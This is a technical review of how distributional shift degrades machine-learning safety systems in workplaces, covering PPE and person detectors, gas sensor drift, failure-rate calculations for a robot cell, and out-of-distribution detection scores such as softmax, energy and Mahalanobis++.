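Research on personal protective equipment (PPE) mostly uses cameras, usually to check whether someone is wearing a helmet or a vest. Wang (2025), in *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*, trained a detector to find workers without a helmet, mask, vest, gloves or safety shoes. The dataset's 3,392 pictures came from 42 surveillance cameras at seven South Korean sites, cameras on the helmets of 35 workers, and two public collections. Wang split the pictures at random, tested the detector on 678 of them, and then ran it on four public collections to look for missing helmets.

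The detector's average precision was 92.4% on its own test pictures and between 85.9% and 88.2% on the public collections. Average precision combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

The detector scored 88.2% and 87.3% on the two of those four collections that had also supplied training pictures. On the other two, with 1,537 and 1,135 pictures, it scored 85.9% and 87.1%, about 5 to 6.5 points below the original 92.4%. Some of that loss may not come from the change of setting, because the random split put frames from the same cameras on both sides, which probably makes 92.4% too high even for the original seven sites.

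Average precision falls when the detector misses more bare heads or raises more false alarms, so a loss of 6 points does not mean that it misses 6% more bare heads. At a site that uses one fixed confidence threshold, misses may rise by more or less than that. The miss rate at that threshold would be more informative for a safety manager.

The loss was larger for small objects. A stricter version of the score fell from 64.8% to between 57.0% and 59.2% for small objects, and from 96.7% to between 92.8% and 94.4% for large ones. *Automated PPE compliance monitoring in industrial environments* (López, Suárez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2025), a study done with a shipyard, found that workers in most of the public pictures were closer to the camera than workers in the yard. Objects in the yard would therefore tend to look smaller, and a detector that does well on the public collections could lose more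 accuracy there than Wang's figures suggest.

Accuracy drops less in difficult conditions when the training pictures included them. Within Wang's own test set, average precision over all five kinds of missing equipment was 88.2% in good light and 86.4% in poor light. It was also 88.2% for workers who stood clear of each other and 86.4% for workers who overlapped. These differences of about 2 points were measured on the same cameras and sites as the training data, so they are little help in predicting accuracy on a first night shift at a new site.

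A test on a second dataset doesn't show how a detector would perform at a new site without retraining if the detector was first retrained on that dataset. In *A PPE detection method based on the advanced YOLOv11 architecture*, Barlybayev, Amangeldy and colleagues (2026) test their method on two collections of helmet pictures and present the second as evidence that it generalises. However, they retrained the detector on pictures from the second collection before testing it there. Its mean average precision of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the standard detector, is evidence that the design works on other data after retraining.

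The collections are also less independent than their number suggests. *Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024) notes that one of them, CHV, consists entirely of pictures selected from two others. Only one collection in its list came from a real industrial plant, a chemical works. Barlybayev and colleagues found no shared pictures between the CHV test set and their second collection, but pictures from a common source may still resemble each other. Some researchers skip the test entirely. *An Improved YOLOv9 Based Object Detection with Attention Mechanism* states that it made no formal comparison across data sets, although its 2,984 pictures came from several sites.

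*Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that surveys have repeatedly found differences between sites and the work of retraining to be among the main barriers for firms that have few labelled images or whose sites change quickly.

At least one paper reports success without retraining. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Amazon that looks for faults in the forks of vertical lifting equipment. They trained it only on laboratory pictures and report that it worked in a variety of warehouses. They credit the camera's position, the timing of each picture, the choice of models and the use of several models together. Fixing the position and timing reduces the shift by making the warehouse pictures resemble the laboratory ones. This would be much harder to arrange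 for a person, who may come from any direction, bend down or walk behind a pallet, than for a steel fork that passes the same point on every trip.

### People near vehicles and mobile robots

The camera on a forklift or an excavator moves, so the background and the light can change within seconds. Dust, rain and darkness add to the shift, and the lens can too. Mobile robots often use fisheye cameras because one of them covers a wide area, but developers usually start from a detector trained on ordinary photographs. *FUSEye* (2026) explains that this is a problem for collision avoidance because people who enter the picture first appear at its edge, where the lens makes them small and compressed. The distortion is therefore strongest when early detection would leave the most time to brake.

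*TrajGATFormer* (2025) predicts the paths of workers and obstacles in factories that make building parts. In its own building, its detector had a recall of 99.4%, missing 0.6% of the objects in the test pictures. The paper reports that the detector struggles in a drastically different environment, and lists lighting, recording equipment and camera position as possible reasons. It gives no score for the other environment, so the size of the loss is unknown.

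*RMP-YOLO* reports how a pedestrian detector trained on one image collection performed on parts of four others, though this was not a workplace test. Recall was 51.2% on WiderPerson, 44.3% on CityPersons, 33.9% on COCO and 32.7% on CrowdHuman, so the detector missed about half to two thirds of the people. The paper's new design changed recall by only −0.5 to +2.5 percentage points compared with the standard detector.

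Those figures don't transfer directly to forklifts, though they would be alarming if they did. The collections contain street scenes and dense crowds, with many people who are tiny or mostly hidden, and a person ten metres behind a forklift is easier to detect. A lower confidence threshold or broader pretraining would probably also reduce the misses. Averages over a whole image collection aren't enough for a buyer, who needs the miss rate by distance, measured from the height of the actual machine, with separate figures for dust, rain, darkness and people who are crouching or partly hidden.

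### Ageing gas sensors

A gas sensor's readings can shift even when the air stays the same, because the sensor ages. A metal-oxide sensor contains a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts on its surface. Months of heat alter the film, and substances from the air can contaminate it.

Suppose the film has a resistance of 100 kΩ in clean air and 20 kΩ in solvent vapour. One common way to summarise the response is to divide the change by the resistance in the gas:

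(100 − 20) / 20 = 4.

If ageing raises both resistances by half, to 150 and 30 kΩ, the result is still 4, so the division cancels the effect of this kind of ageing. But if the film becomes less responsive and the same vapour lowers its resistance only to 40 kΩ, the result is (100 − 40) / 40 = 1.5. A fresh sensor might give that value for a much lower concentration of vapour, so a model trained on fresh sensors would underestimate the danger. This is a concept shift, so a check of the readings alone could miss it.

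The standard data for studying sensor drift come from Vergara and colleagues, who exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) over 36 months. According to *Anchor PCA* (2026), the 13,910 measurements are grouped by date into ten batches, from months 1 and 2 in the first to month 36 in the last. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) reports that the sensors ran at 400 °C and that Vergara and colleagues left a five-month gap to let contamination build up.

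A fair test for sensor ageing uses early batches for training and later ones for testing. A random split would put fresh and aged readings in both sets and hide the effect of ageing. Even with a split by date, a change in the mix of gases, which is a prior shift, can move the score without any ageing, so *Anchor PCA* charts the share of each gas in every batch.

The measurements in this data set took place in a 60 ml chamber with a constant flow of gas, whereas air in a workshop moves and the sensor may hang far from the leak. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* calls it the only data set that fully represents sensor drift in a practical setting, which seems generous. In another data set by Vergara and colleagues, the distance between the gas source and the sensors increased from 1 to 4 metres. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025)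 reports that the signal at 4 metres had almost disappeared into the noise. A model trained with the sensor close to the source could therefore fail on the day of installation, before the sensor's film ages.

Recent results on the 36-month data are harder to use for safety than they look. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports strong performance on these data, but follows convention by giving each method's score for the gas on which it does best. A worker's safety depends on performance on whichever gas leaks, so each method's lowest score across the six gases would be more useful.

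A newer set of recordings, made with a 62-channel array over twelve months, gives more informative figures. In *LDAC-Net* (2026), four standard models correctly identified between 43.4% and 59.2% of the samples from the raw signals. When the models used the difference between earlier and later readings instead, accuracy rose for three of them and fell for the fourth. Taking differences removes a constant offset, but it can't restore sensitivity that the film has lost. The study's new method identified 70.6% of the samples correctly. Some of its errors may come from gases that are hard to tell apart even with fresh sensors.

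### Accident records

Accidents would be the most direct evidence of the harm a failed detection causes. *Personen-/Objekterkennung, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (Netzwerk Baumaschinen, 2024), a German guide to detecting people around construction machines, states that serious and fatal accidents keep happening because nobody notices in time that a person is in the danger zone. This is a reason to install detectors, but it doesn't indicate how often a learned detector fails, because the guide is describing the limits of a driver's view and attention.

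In a 2023 case often cited in this context, an industrial robot killed a man at a produce plant in South Korea, reportedly after mistaking him for a box. That description fits both a learned model that misclassified a person and a simple light sensor, which cannot tell a man from a box. To count the death as a machine-learning failure, an investigator would have to establish what software the robot used and what output it produced at the time. Counting it as a case of distributional shift would also require knowing what the training data contained.

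An absence of recorded accidents would also be weak evidence of safety. Most misses injure nobody, because the person is far enough away or the driver brakes, and they are not recorded as misses unless someone reviews the video. Showing that the failure rate is low also takes many operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate and none occurs in T hours, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate is about 3/T per hour. After 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, one can conclude only that a fleet's rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is not enough for PL b. Reaching the PL b limit of 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 hours, and the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million. Because the calculation assumes a constant rate, hours from before a change of site, season or workforce may not count.

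## What does a shift do to a calculated failure rate?

Few developers can test a system until it has run for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so most calculate a failure rate from a much smaller test. Kurzidem and colleagues did this for the robot cell in Munich. Their arithmetic is correct, but the resulting rate depends on a condition that distributional shift tends to violate.

### A test set of difficult scenes

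Based on a risk assessment, Kurzidem and colleagues required that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. For the model, this meant that the miss rate within the operational design domain (ODD) had to be low enough to meet PL b.

Besides the limits on walking speed, the ODD assumes that nobody accelerates faster than 2,000 mm/s². The use case also assumes that workers are trained and follow the site's safety rules, that the AGVs stop automatically for people, and that other measures deal with vibration.

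The three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth images from different angles, so that one camera might see a person whom another could not. The team looked for scenes in which typical detectors struggle and recorded more of them. The test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 annotated persons. Someone who appears in ten frames counts ten times. The model missed 1,897 of the 7,532, a miss rate of 0.2518.

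The set is deliberately hard and even includes people who are completely covered. The 25% miss rate is therefore probably higher than the rate on an ordinary day in the hall, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how often such scenes occur there.

The three groups of safety-critical failures involved partly hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected clothing. The extra cameras help with partly hidden people, and more varied training images can help with the other two groups.

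### Why nine frames seem to be enough

A model that misses a quarter of the people in single frames is far from PL b. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore propose combining consecutive frames, so that the system misses a person only if the model misses them in every frame. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(miss in all n frames) = 0.2518ⁿ.

Eight frames give about 0.000016, which is still above the PL b limit of 0.00001. Nine give about 0.000004, which is below it.

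The size of the test set is not the weak point. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, a template for safety arguments in automated driving, add an allowance for sampling error to a measured miss rate m from N cases. At 99% confidence the upper limit is

m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N).

For the Munich data this gives 26.5%, and 0.265⁹ is about 0.0000064, still below the limit. (The formula treats the 7,532 annotations as independent, which is generous if some come from the same scene.)

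Nine frames are enough only while the miss rate per frame stays below 27.8%, which is less than three percentage points above the measured value. If a shift doubled the miss rate per frame, the probability of nine misses would rise 512-fold (2⁹), to about 0.2%.

Combining frames this way also increases false alarms, because one false detection in nine frames is enough to stop the arm. If each empty frame had an independent 1% chance of producing a false detection, 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6% of groups of nine empty frames would stop the arm.

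Requiring several detections reduces that problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example in which a camera on a taxiing aircraft is used to detect no-entry signs. The system reports a sign if the model detects it in at least six of twelve images. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and misses are independent between images, the system fails to report a sign with probability 0.00005, which is below the target of 0.0002. But a shift that doubled the miss rate per image to 20% would raise this probability to 0.0039, about 20 times the target.

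### Misses that repeat

These calculations all assume independence. Kurzidem and colleagues write that the frames must be "statistically independent and free from systematic errors or functional insufficiencies". The three groups of failures in their study are functional insufficiencies. Such failures can also persist across consecutive frames, because tying a shoe takes several seconds and a worker may wear a fire suit for hours.

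Some misses vary from frame to frame. If a person's score is usually close to the detection threshold, a little image noise can push it over in one frame and under in the next, so an extra frame gives another chance to detect the person. If the score is far below the threshold because the training data included no such suit, noise makes no difference.

An average miss rate does not show whether misses are random or affect the same people every time. In one hall, the model might miss everyone in a random quarter of the frames. In another, it might miss the same quarter of the people in every frame and always detect the rest. A test on single frames gives a 25% miss rate for both halls, but the probability of missing a person in all of nine frames is 0.000004 in the first hall and still 25% in the second.

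As an illustration, suppose that a shift brings in a small group of people whom the model always misses, such as contractors in unfamiliar suits, and that they account for 1% of approaches to the arm. For everyone else, the misses are independent at the measured rate. The probability that the system misses an approaching person is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.010004.

Combining 90 frames instead of nine would barely change the miss probability, which cannot fall below 1% because 1% of people are always missed.

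Some misses fall between these extremes and last for a while. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detections are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It proposes giving each tracked object a hidden state that represents whether the detector can currently detect it.

In a simpler model, a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next with probability r. The probability of nine misses in a row is then 0.2518 · r⁸, which is 0.1% for r = 0.5 and 11% for r = 0.9. With r = 0.9, getting this probability below 0.00001 would take 98 frames, and each frame delays the stop.

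Driving simulations support the emphasis on how long failures last. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its detector failed from time to time. The length of the detection gaps affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did. A car with a low average detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

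Salay and colleagues deal with the problem by calculating a separate rate for each condition that affects perception. They treat location errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car as recurring in every frame. With c for the condition, the total is

P(miss) = Σ P(c) · P(miss in all frames | c).

A shift can change how often a condition occurs, P(c), or the probability of a miss under that condition. A new work suit adds a condition with a high miss probability, while a busier maintenance schedule makes an existing condition more common. For road traffic, Salay and colleagues suggest estimating P(c) from sources such as weather records and vehicle sales. A factory could perhaps use staff rosters and workwear orders, but it would have to know which conditions to look for.

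### Failures per approach and per hour

Apart from the issue of independence, the nine-frame calculation also compares two different quantities. The PL b limit is a number of dangerous failures per hour, but 0.2518⁹ is the probability of missing one person during one approach. Comparing them directly is correct only if there is one approach per hour.

In the aircraft example, Pai converts a target of 0.0004 per flight into a target of 0.0002 per no-entry sign, because an aircraft was assumed to meet two of these signs per flight on average.

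Assume that the robot cell has ten approaches an hour. If misses in the nine frames are independent, the rate is 10 × 0.000004 = 0.00004 missed approaches per hour, four times the PL b limit of 0.00001. Using ten frames brings the rate to just above the limit, and using eleven brings it well below, so the problem is easy to fix when misses are independent. The table shows what happens when they are not. Its figures are illustrative and also assume ten approaches an hour.

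| Assumption about misses | Missed approaches per hour, 9 frames | Missed approaches per hour, 11 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |
| Half of all misses continue into the next frame | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1% of approaching people always missed, the rest independent | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the system misses one approaching person every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the limit. Some of these people would leave before the arm reached them. But even if only one missed approach in 100 led to a dangerous failure, the rate would be 100 times the limit.

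The number of approaches can shift too. If a new walkway raises it from 10 to 100 an hour, every figure in the table grows tenfold.

A failure rate "per approach" also fits poorly when somebody works beside the arm for an hour. At ten frames per second, the system would make 4,000 separate nine-frame decisions about that person. If the arm could restart whenever nine consecutive frames seemed empty, then even if misses were independent, there would be 4,000 × 0.000004 = 0.016 wrong restarts per hour, or about one every 60 hours. A designer therefore has to define what counts as one opportunity to fail before calculating a rate.

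### Random and systematic failures

Functional safety, the branch of engineering behind the performance levels, distinguishes between random and systematic failures. A relay breaking down is a random failure. According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a systematic failure has a cause that can be removed only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation.

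Duplicating equipment works well against random failures, because two relays rarely break at the same moment, but it can fail completely against systematic ones. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a power surge, which can disable both of the standard controllers that monitor a machine in parallel. Similarly, a gap in a model's training data affects all nine frames that pass through it. Three cameras help when a box hides someone from only one of them, but not when the person wears a fire suit that is unlike the training data from every angle. A second method that works on a different principle, such as the motion detection in the Munich cell, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

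Distributional shift counts as a systematic failure because the error recurs whenever the same situation does. Hauke and colleagues name use in the wrong environment as a possible cause of systematic failure, and warn that even excellent failure probabilities are of no benefit if designers overlook such basic points. ISO 13849 addresses systematic failures through a list of measures and a purely qualitative analysis. A failure rate calculated from hardware reliability therefore does not account for shift, such as when the whole workforce starts wearing different overalls.

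Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, go further and call errors triggered by shift a new class of failure. They argue that traditional assessments examine design documents and code, whereas a model's behaviour comes from data. This is a good reason to examine the training data as well, but the errors still fit the older definition because they recur until someone retrains the model or restricts its use.

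Engineers disagree about whether to assign such failures a probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety by random failure rates is infeasible and does not help find the design faults that cause the failures. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) says that the general standard IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical reliability requirement for software because it treats software failures as systematic. But *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) argues that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it helps carry out, and that developers should have to show that the software meets it.

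Pai explains how a deterministic program can have a failure probability. A model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, but nobody knows which image will come next. Its failure probability is therefore its expected error in use, counting each wrong answer as 1.

This definition is sound, and it also explains the objection, because the resulting failure rate can change when the workplace does, even if nobody changes the model. Relays have a milder version of this problem, since their failure rates assume operation within limits such as a temperature range. A relay's data sheet can list those limits in a few lines, but a detector's could hardly list every pose and garment for which its miss rate holds.

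### How many approaches without a miss?

A team could avoid the assumption about frames by testing whole approaches. If the true miss probability is p, the probability of n independent approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below some limit with 95% confidence, n must be so large that a system exactly at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

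(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The rule of three, which gives the 3/T limit for operating hours, also applies to the number of approaches. Showing that the miss probability is below 0.00001 requires about 300,000 approaches without a miss for 95% confidence, or about 460,000 for 99%. If one miss occurs, the number for 95% confidence rises to about 474,000.

Supporting a limit of 0.00001 misses per approach takes 300,000 approaches. At ten approaches an hour, that is 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation. To support the same limit per hour, the miss probability per approach must be ten times lower, which takes 3 million approaches and about 34 years. The nine-frame calculation is appealing because it needs only a few thousand annotated images.

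Counting each frame as a trial would overstate the amount of independent evidence. A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 300,000 frames in just over eight hours, and they may all show the same six people in the same six jackets.

A calculated failure rate is valid only for the input distribution that the team sampled. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which its critical function routinely fails. A particular combination of inputs activates this mode, but the operating records contain no such inputs, so the software appears very reliable. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that no one would have expected from the records.

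The same could happen in the robot cell. Suppose the system passes 300,000 approaches without a miss, and none of them involved a fire suit. If people in fire suits later make up one approach in 1,000 and the model always misses them, the miss probability is at least 0.001, or 100 times the limit the trial supported.

A team can still draw a weaker conclusion after a limited covariate shift. If no kind of approach becomes more than k times as common as it was in the trial, the overall miss probability can grow by at most a factor of k. A team that could justify k = 3 could therefore claim a miss probability below 0.00003. The bound does not apply if the shift introduces a kind of approach that had no chance of occurring in the trial, because no value of k is large enough.

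Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the records contain every failure. A person detector's misses are hard to record because they produce no output. One possible solution is to run the model alongside a conventional protective device. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a demonstration in which the camera system serves as an assistance system in addition to devices such as light barriers. If the barrier reacted and the model reported nobody, the model may have missed a person. Someone would have to check the video, because the barrier also reacts to AGVs.

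## How can software tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A light barrier can reveal some of a camera system's misses, but only where its beam runs. A runtime monitor, software that checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation, can work wherever the model does. Many of these monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because models tend to make more errors on them.

### A score and a threshold

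Nearly every OOD detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If a higher score means a more familiar input, the rule is

familiar if S(x) ≥ λ, unfamiliar if S(x) < λ.

Engineers can set the threshold λ without any unfamiliar examples. They compute the scores of familiar inputs that they kept out of training, and choose λ so that a fixed share of those scores lies above it. Researchers usually set the share at 95%. With 1,000 familiar images, λ lies just above the 50 lowest scores.

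That setting would be useless for stopping a robot arm because it produces false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, or one every two seconds on average at ten frames per second. To get only one false alarm an hour, the threshold λ would have to be low enough to accept all but one in 36,000 familiar frames. Finding that threshold takes several times 36,000 familiar frames, and lowering λ also lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

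Researchers compare detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is here the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above the threshold that 95% of familiar inputs exceed. It stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which can mislead a safety engineer because "positive" here means familiar. In safety terms, FPR95 is the monitor's miss rate when its false-alarm rate is 5%. A monitor that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

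A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a high miss rate (FPR95). *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on several collections of unfamiliar photographs. For one image classifier, the highest AUROC was 83.3% on one collection and 84.2% on another, but the lowest FPR95 was 48.2% on the first and 65.0% on the second.

Scores of this kind cannot detect every problem. After a prior shift, each image is still familiar, so only tests on batches of data can detect the change. Even a perfect test of familiarity would also miss the errors on familiar inputs that Hodge and colleagues trace to the model's structure or training, such as a traffic sign that the model never learned because the chosen settings favoured the overall score.

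### Scores from the model's output

The oldest score in common use is the model's own confidence in its top class, known as the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function computes it from the class scores f_k, which are called logits:

S(x) = max_k e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this rule in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) applies the rule in industry to find kinds of fault that a classifier has no class for.

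This method works if confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even if the confidence itself is inaccurate. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The AUROC was still 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The method did badly when unfamiliar inputs were similar to the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on words from weblogs was 61%.

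Low confidence can also mean that a familiar image is difficult. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, ResNet-50. The softmax score had an AUROC of 90.7% when the test used only familiar images that the network classified correctly, and 67.7% when it used only those that the network misclassified. Researchers count an alarm on a familiar image as a mistake, but a robot cell would benefit from an alarm on any image that the model will misclassify.

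Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p_k = e^(f_k/T) / Σ e^(f_r/T).

A high temperature lowers the top confidence for all inputs, and it can also change how the inputs rank by confidence. With T = 1, the logits (10, 6, 6) give a top confidence of 96.5% and (10, 7, 1) give 95.2%. With T = 10, they give 42.7% and 46.6%. The order changes because the top confidence depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival class at a low temperature, but on the gaps to all the other classes at a high one.

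ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, adds a second step. It shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top confidence, then runs the network again on the altered image. The shift tends to raise the confidence more for familiar images, which widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar ones. Developers often choose ε and the temperature T using examples of unfamiliar images, so the values may suit those examples better than the unfamiliar images the system receives in the plant.

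No temperature can help with a limitation of the softmax itself, which depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (10, 6, 5) and (5, 1, 0) have the same differences, so they give the same top confidence:

1 / (1 + e^(−4) + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.976.

The energy score keeps the information that the softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy as

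E(x) = −T · log Σ e^(f_k/T)

and use S(x) = −E(x) as the score. With T = 1 this is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is 10.02 for (10, 6, 5) and 5.02 for (5, 1, 0), so a threshold of 8 would accept the first input and flag the second. In a real case from the same paper, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

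Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data, and that energy therefore tracks how common an input is. But the usual training loss doesn't directly favour larger logits. It is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, which is the same for both sets of logits in the example. Whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy therefore depends on the network and how it was trained. The measurements are consistent with this, since the benefit of using energy varied between networks. Energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% for the network in the original paper. But when Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, averaged over 44 newer networks, energy had an FPR95 of 53.0% and the plain softmax score 52.7%.

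### Scores from the model's features

Just before it computes the logits, a network summarises the image as a feature vector φ(x), a list of often about a thousand numbers. An image unlike anything in the training data can still produce ordinary logits, but its feature vector may show that it is unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the distance from φ(x) to the nearest class. The developer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their class means. The score is

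S(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose familiar images of people have just two features, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A point 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is ordinary, but a point 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.5² = 16, which is rare.

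The method assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption, mainly because the length of the feature vector varies too much. The method treated images with short feature vectors as familiar whether they were or not. Black and single-colour images, such as those from a camera with a covered lens, often produce short vectors.

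Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before any other step:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.

They then tried 17 kinds of simple artificial image, and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of those images. The original score failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds for three networks, and the corrected score failed on none. A different correction, the relative Mahalanobis score of Ren and colleagues (2021), subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, so that features common to all images count for less.

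The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2022) store the normalised feature vectors of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to the k-th closest:

S(x) = −‖φ̂(x) − φ̂₍ₖ₎‖.

Measuring the distance to the nearest stored images helps when a class has several separate groups. If the training images show people standing and people sitting on a vehicle, the mean of the class "person" may lie between the two groups, where there are no real images. An input at that mean would get the most familiar Mahalanobis score possible, but its distance to the nearest stored images would be large.

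Virtual-logit matching (ViM), from a 2022 paper by Haoqi Wang and colleagues, combines features with logits. Most of the variation in the training features lies along a limited number of directions. Let r(x) be the length of the part of the feature vector that falls outside them. ViM multiplies r(x) by a constant α, treats the product as the logit of an extra class, "unfamiliar", and computes that class's confidence:

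p₀(x) = e^(α·r(x)) / (e^(α·r(x)) + Σ e^(f_k)).

The constant α makes the extra logit equal, on average over the training data, to the largest ordinary logit. For the logits (10, 6, 5), an extra logit of 4 gives p₀ = 0.2%, and an extra logit of 12 gives 88%. The monitor raises an alarm if p₀ exceeds its threshold.

### Ensembles, reconstruction and training with outliers

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting points. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised the method for deep networks in 2017. The members usually agree on familiar inputs, because the training data forced them to, and may disagree elsewhere. One measure of disagreement uses the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k · log p_k, which is high when confidence is spread over several classes. For M members with confidences p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the disagreement is

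D(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m).

Suppose one member gives "person" a probability of 98% and another gives it 2%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69. The members' entropies average 0.10, so D is 0.59. If both members give 50%, the average is still 50%, but D is zero because their predictions are identical. A blurred image of a familiar scene and an image unlike any in the training data can therefore have the same average confidence but different values of D.

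Ensembles are limited because their members normally learn from the same data. If no training image showed a fire-protection suit, five networks may all miss a person wearing one, and their agreement would then look like good evidence that nobody is there.

Reconstruction error needs no classifier. The developer trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress familiar images into a short code and rebuild them from it. The score is the negative difference between the image and its rebuilt version x̂:

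S(x) = −‖x − x̂‖².

Using reconstruction quality to detect unfamiliar images assumes that an autoencoder can rebuild only the kind of image it was trained on. This assumption often fails in practice, since a capable autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar images too, and almost any autoencoder can rebuild a plain grey image. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a detector that used reconstruction quality, and it beat the softmax score on some tasks but not all.

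The remaining approach changes the model's training. Outlier exposure, from a group around Hendrycks, shows the network a large set of unrelated images and penalises confident answers on them. Liu and colleagues use the energy instead, with this extra penalty:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

Here x_in is a familiar image and x_out is an outlier. The penalty is zero once familiar images have an energy below m_in and outliers have one above m_out. In the paper, the network's FPR95 was 33.0% using the energy score without training on outliers, 8.5% with outlier exposure, and 3.3% with the energy penalty.

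These are the lowest miss rates in the paper, but they depend on how well the training outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs that the model meets later. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, training on noise hardly lowered confidence on photographs that resembled the familiar ones. The outliers for the energy penalty came from a huge, varied collection of web images, which probably had much in common with the test images. A plant could gather its own outliers, such as pictures taken through a dirty lens. Pictures of workers in fire suits would be more useful as ordinary training examples labeled "person", because the model could then learn to detect the workers instead of only raising an alarm.

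### Which scores work best?

The table gives FPR95 in percent, so lower is better. The first column of figures is Müller and Hein's average over 44 networks and five collections of unfamiliar photographs. The other columns come from the harder test by Rozumnyi and colleagues. It consists of 655 photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection for image classifiers. ImageNet's builders had mistakenly labelled each photograph as one of those classes, so the photographs look much like the known classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray.

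| Score | 44 networks, average | Hard test, ResNet-50 | Hard test, EVA02-L | Hard test, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7 | 85.8 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 88.9 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 91.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 91.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 82.3 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
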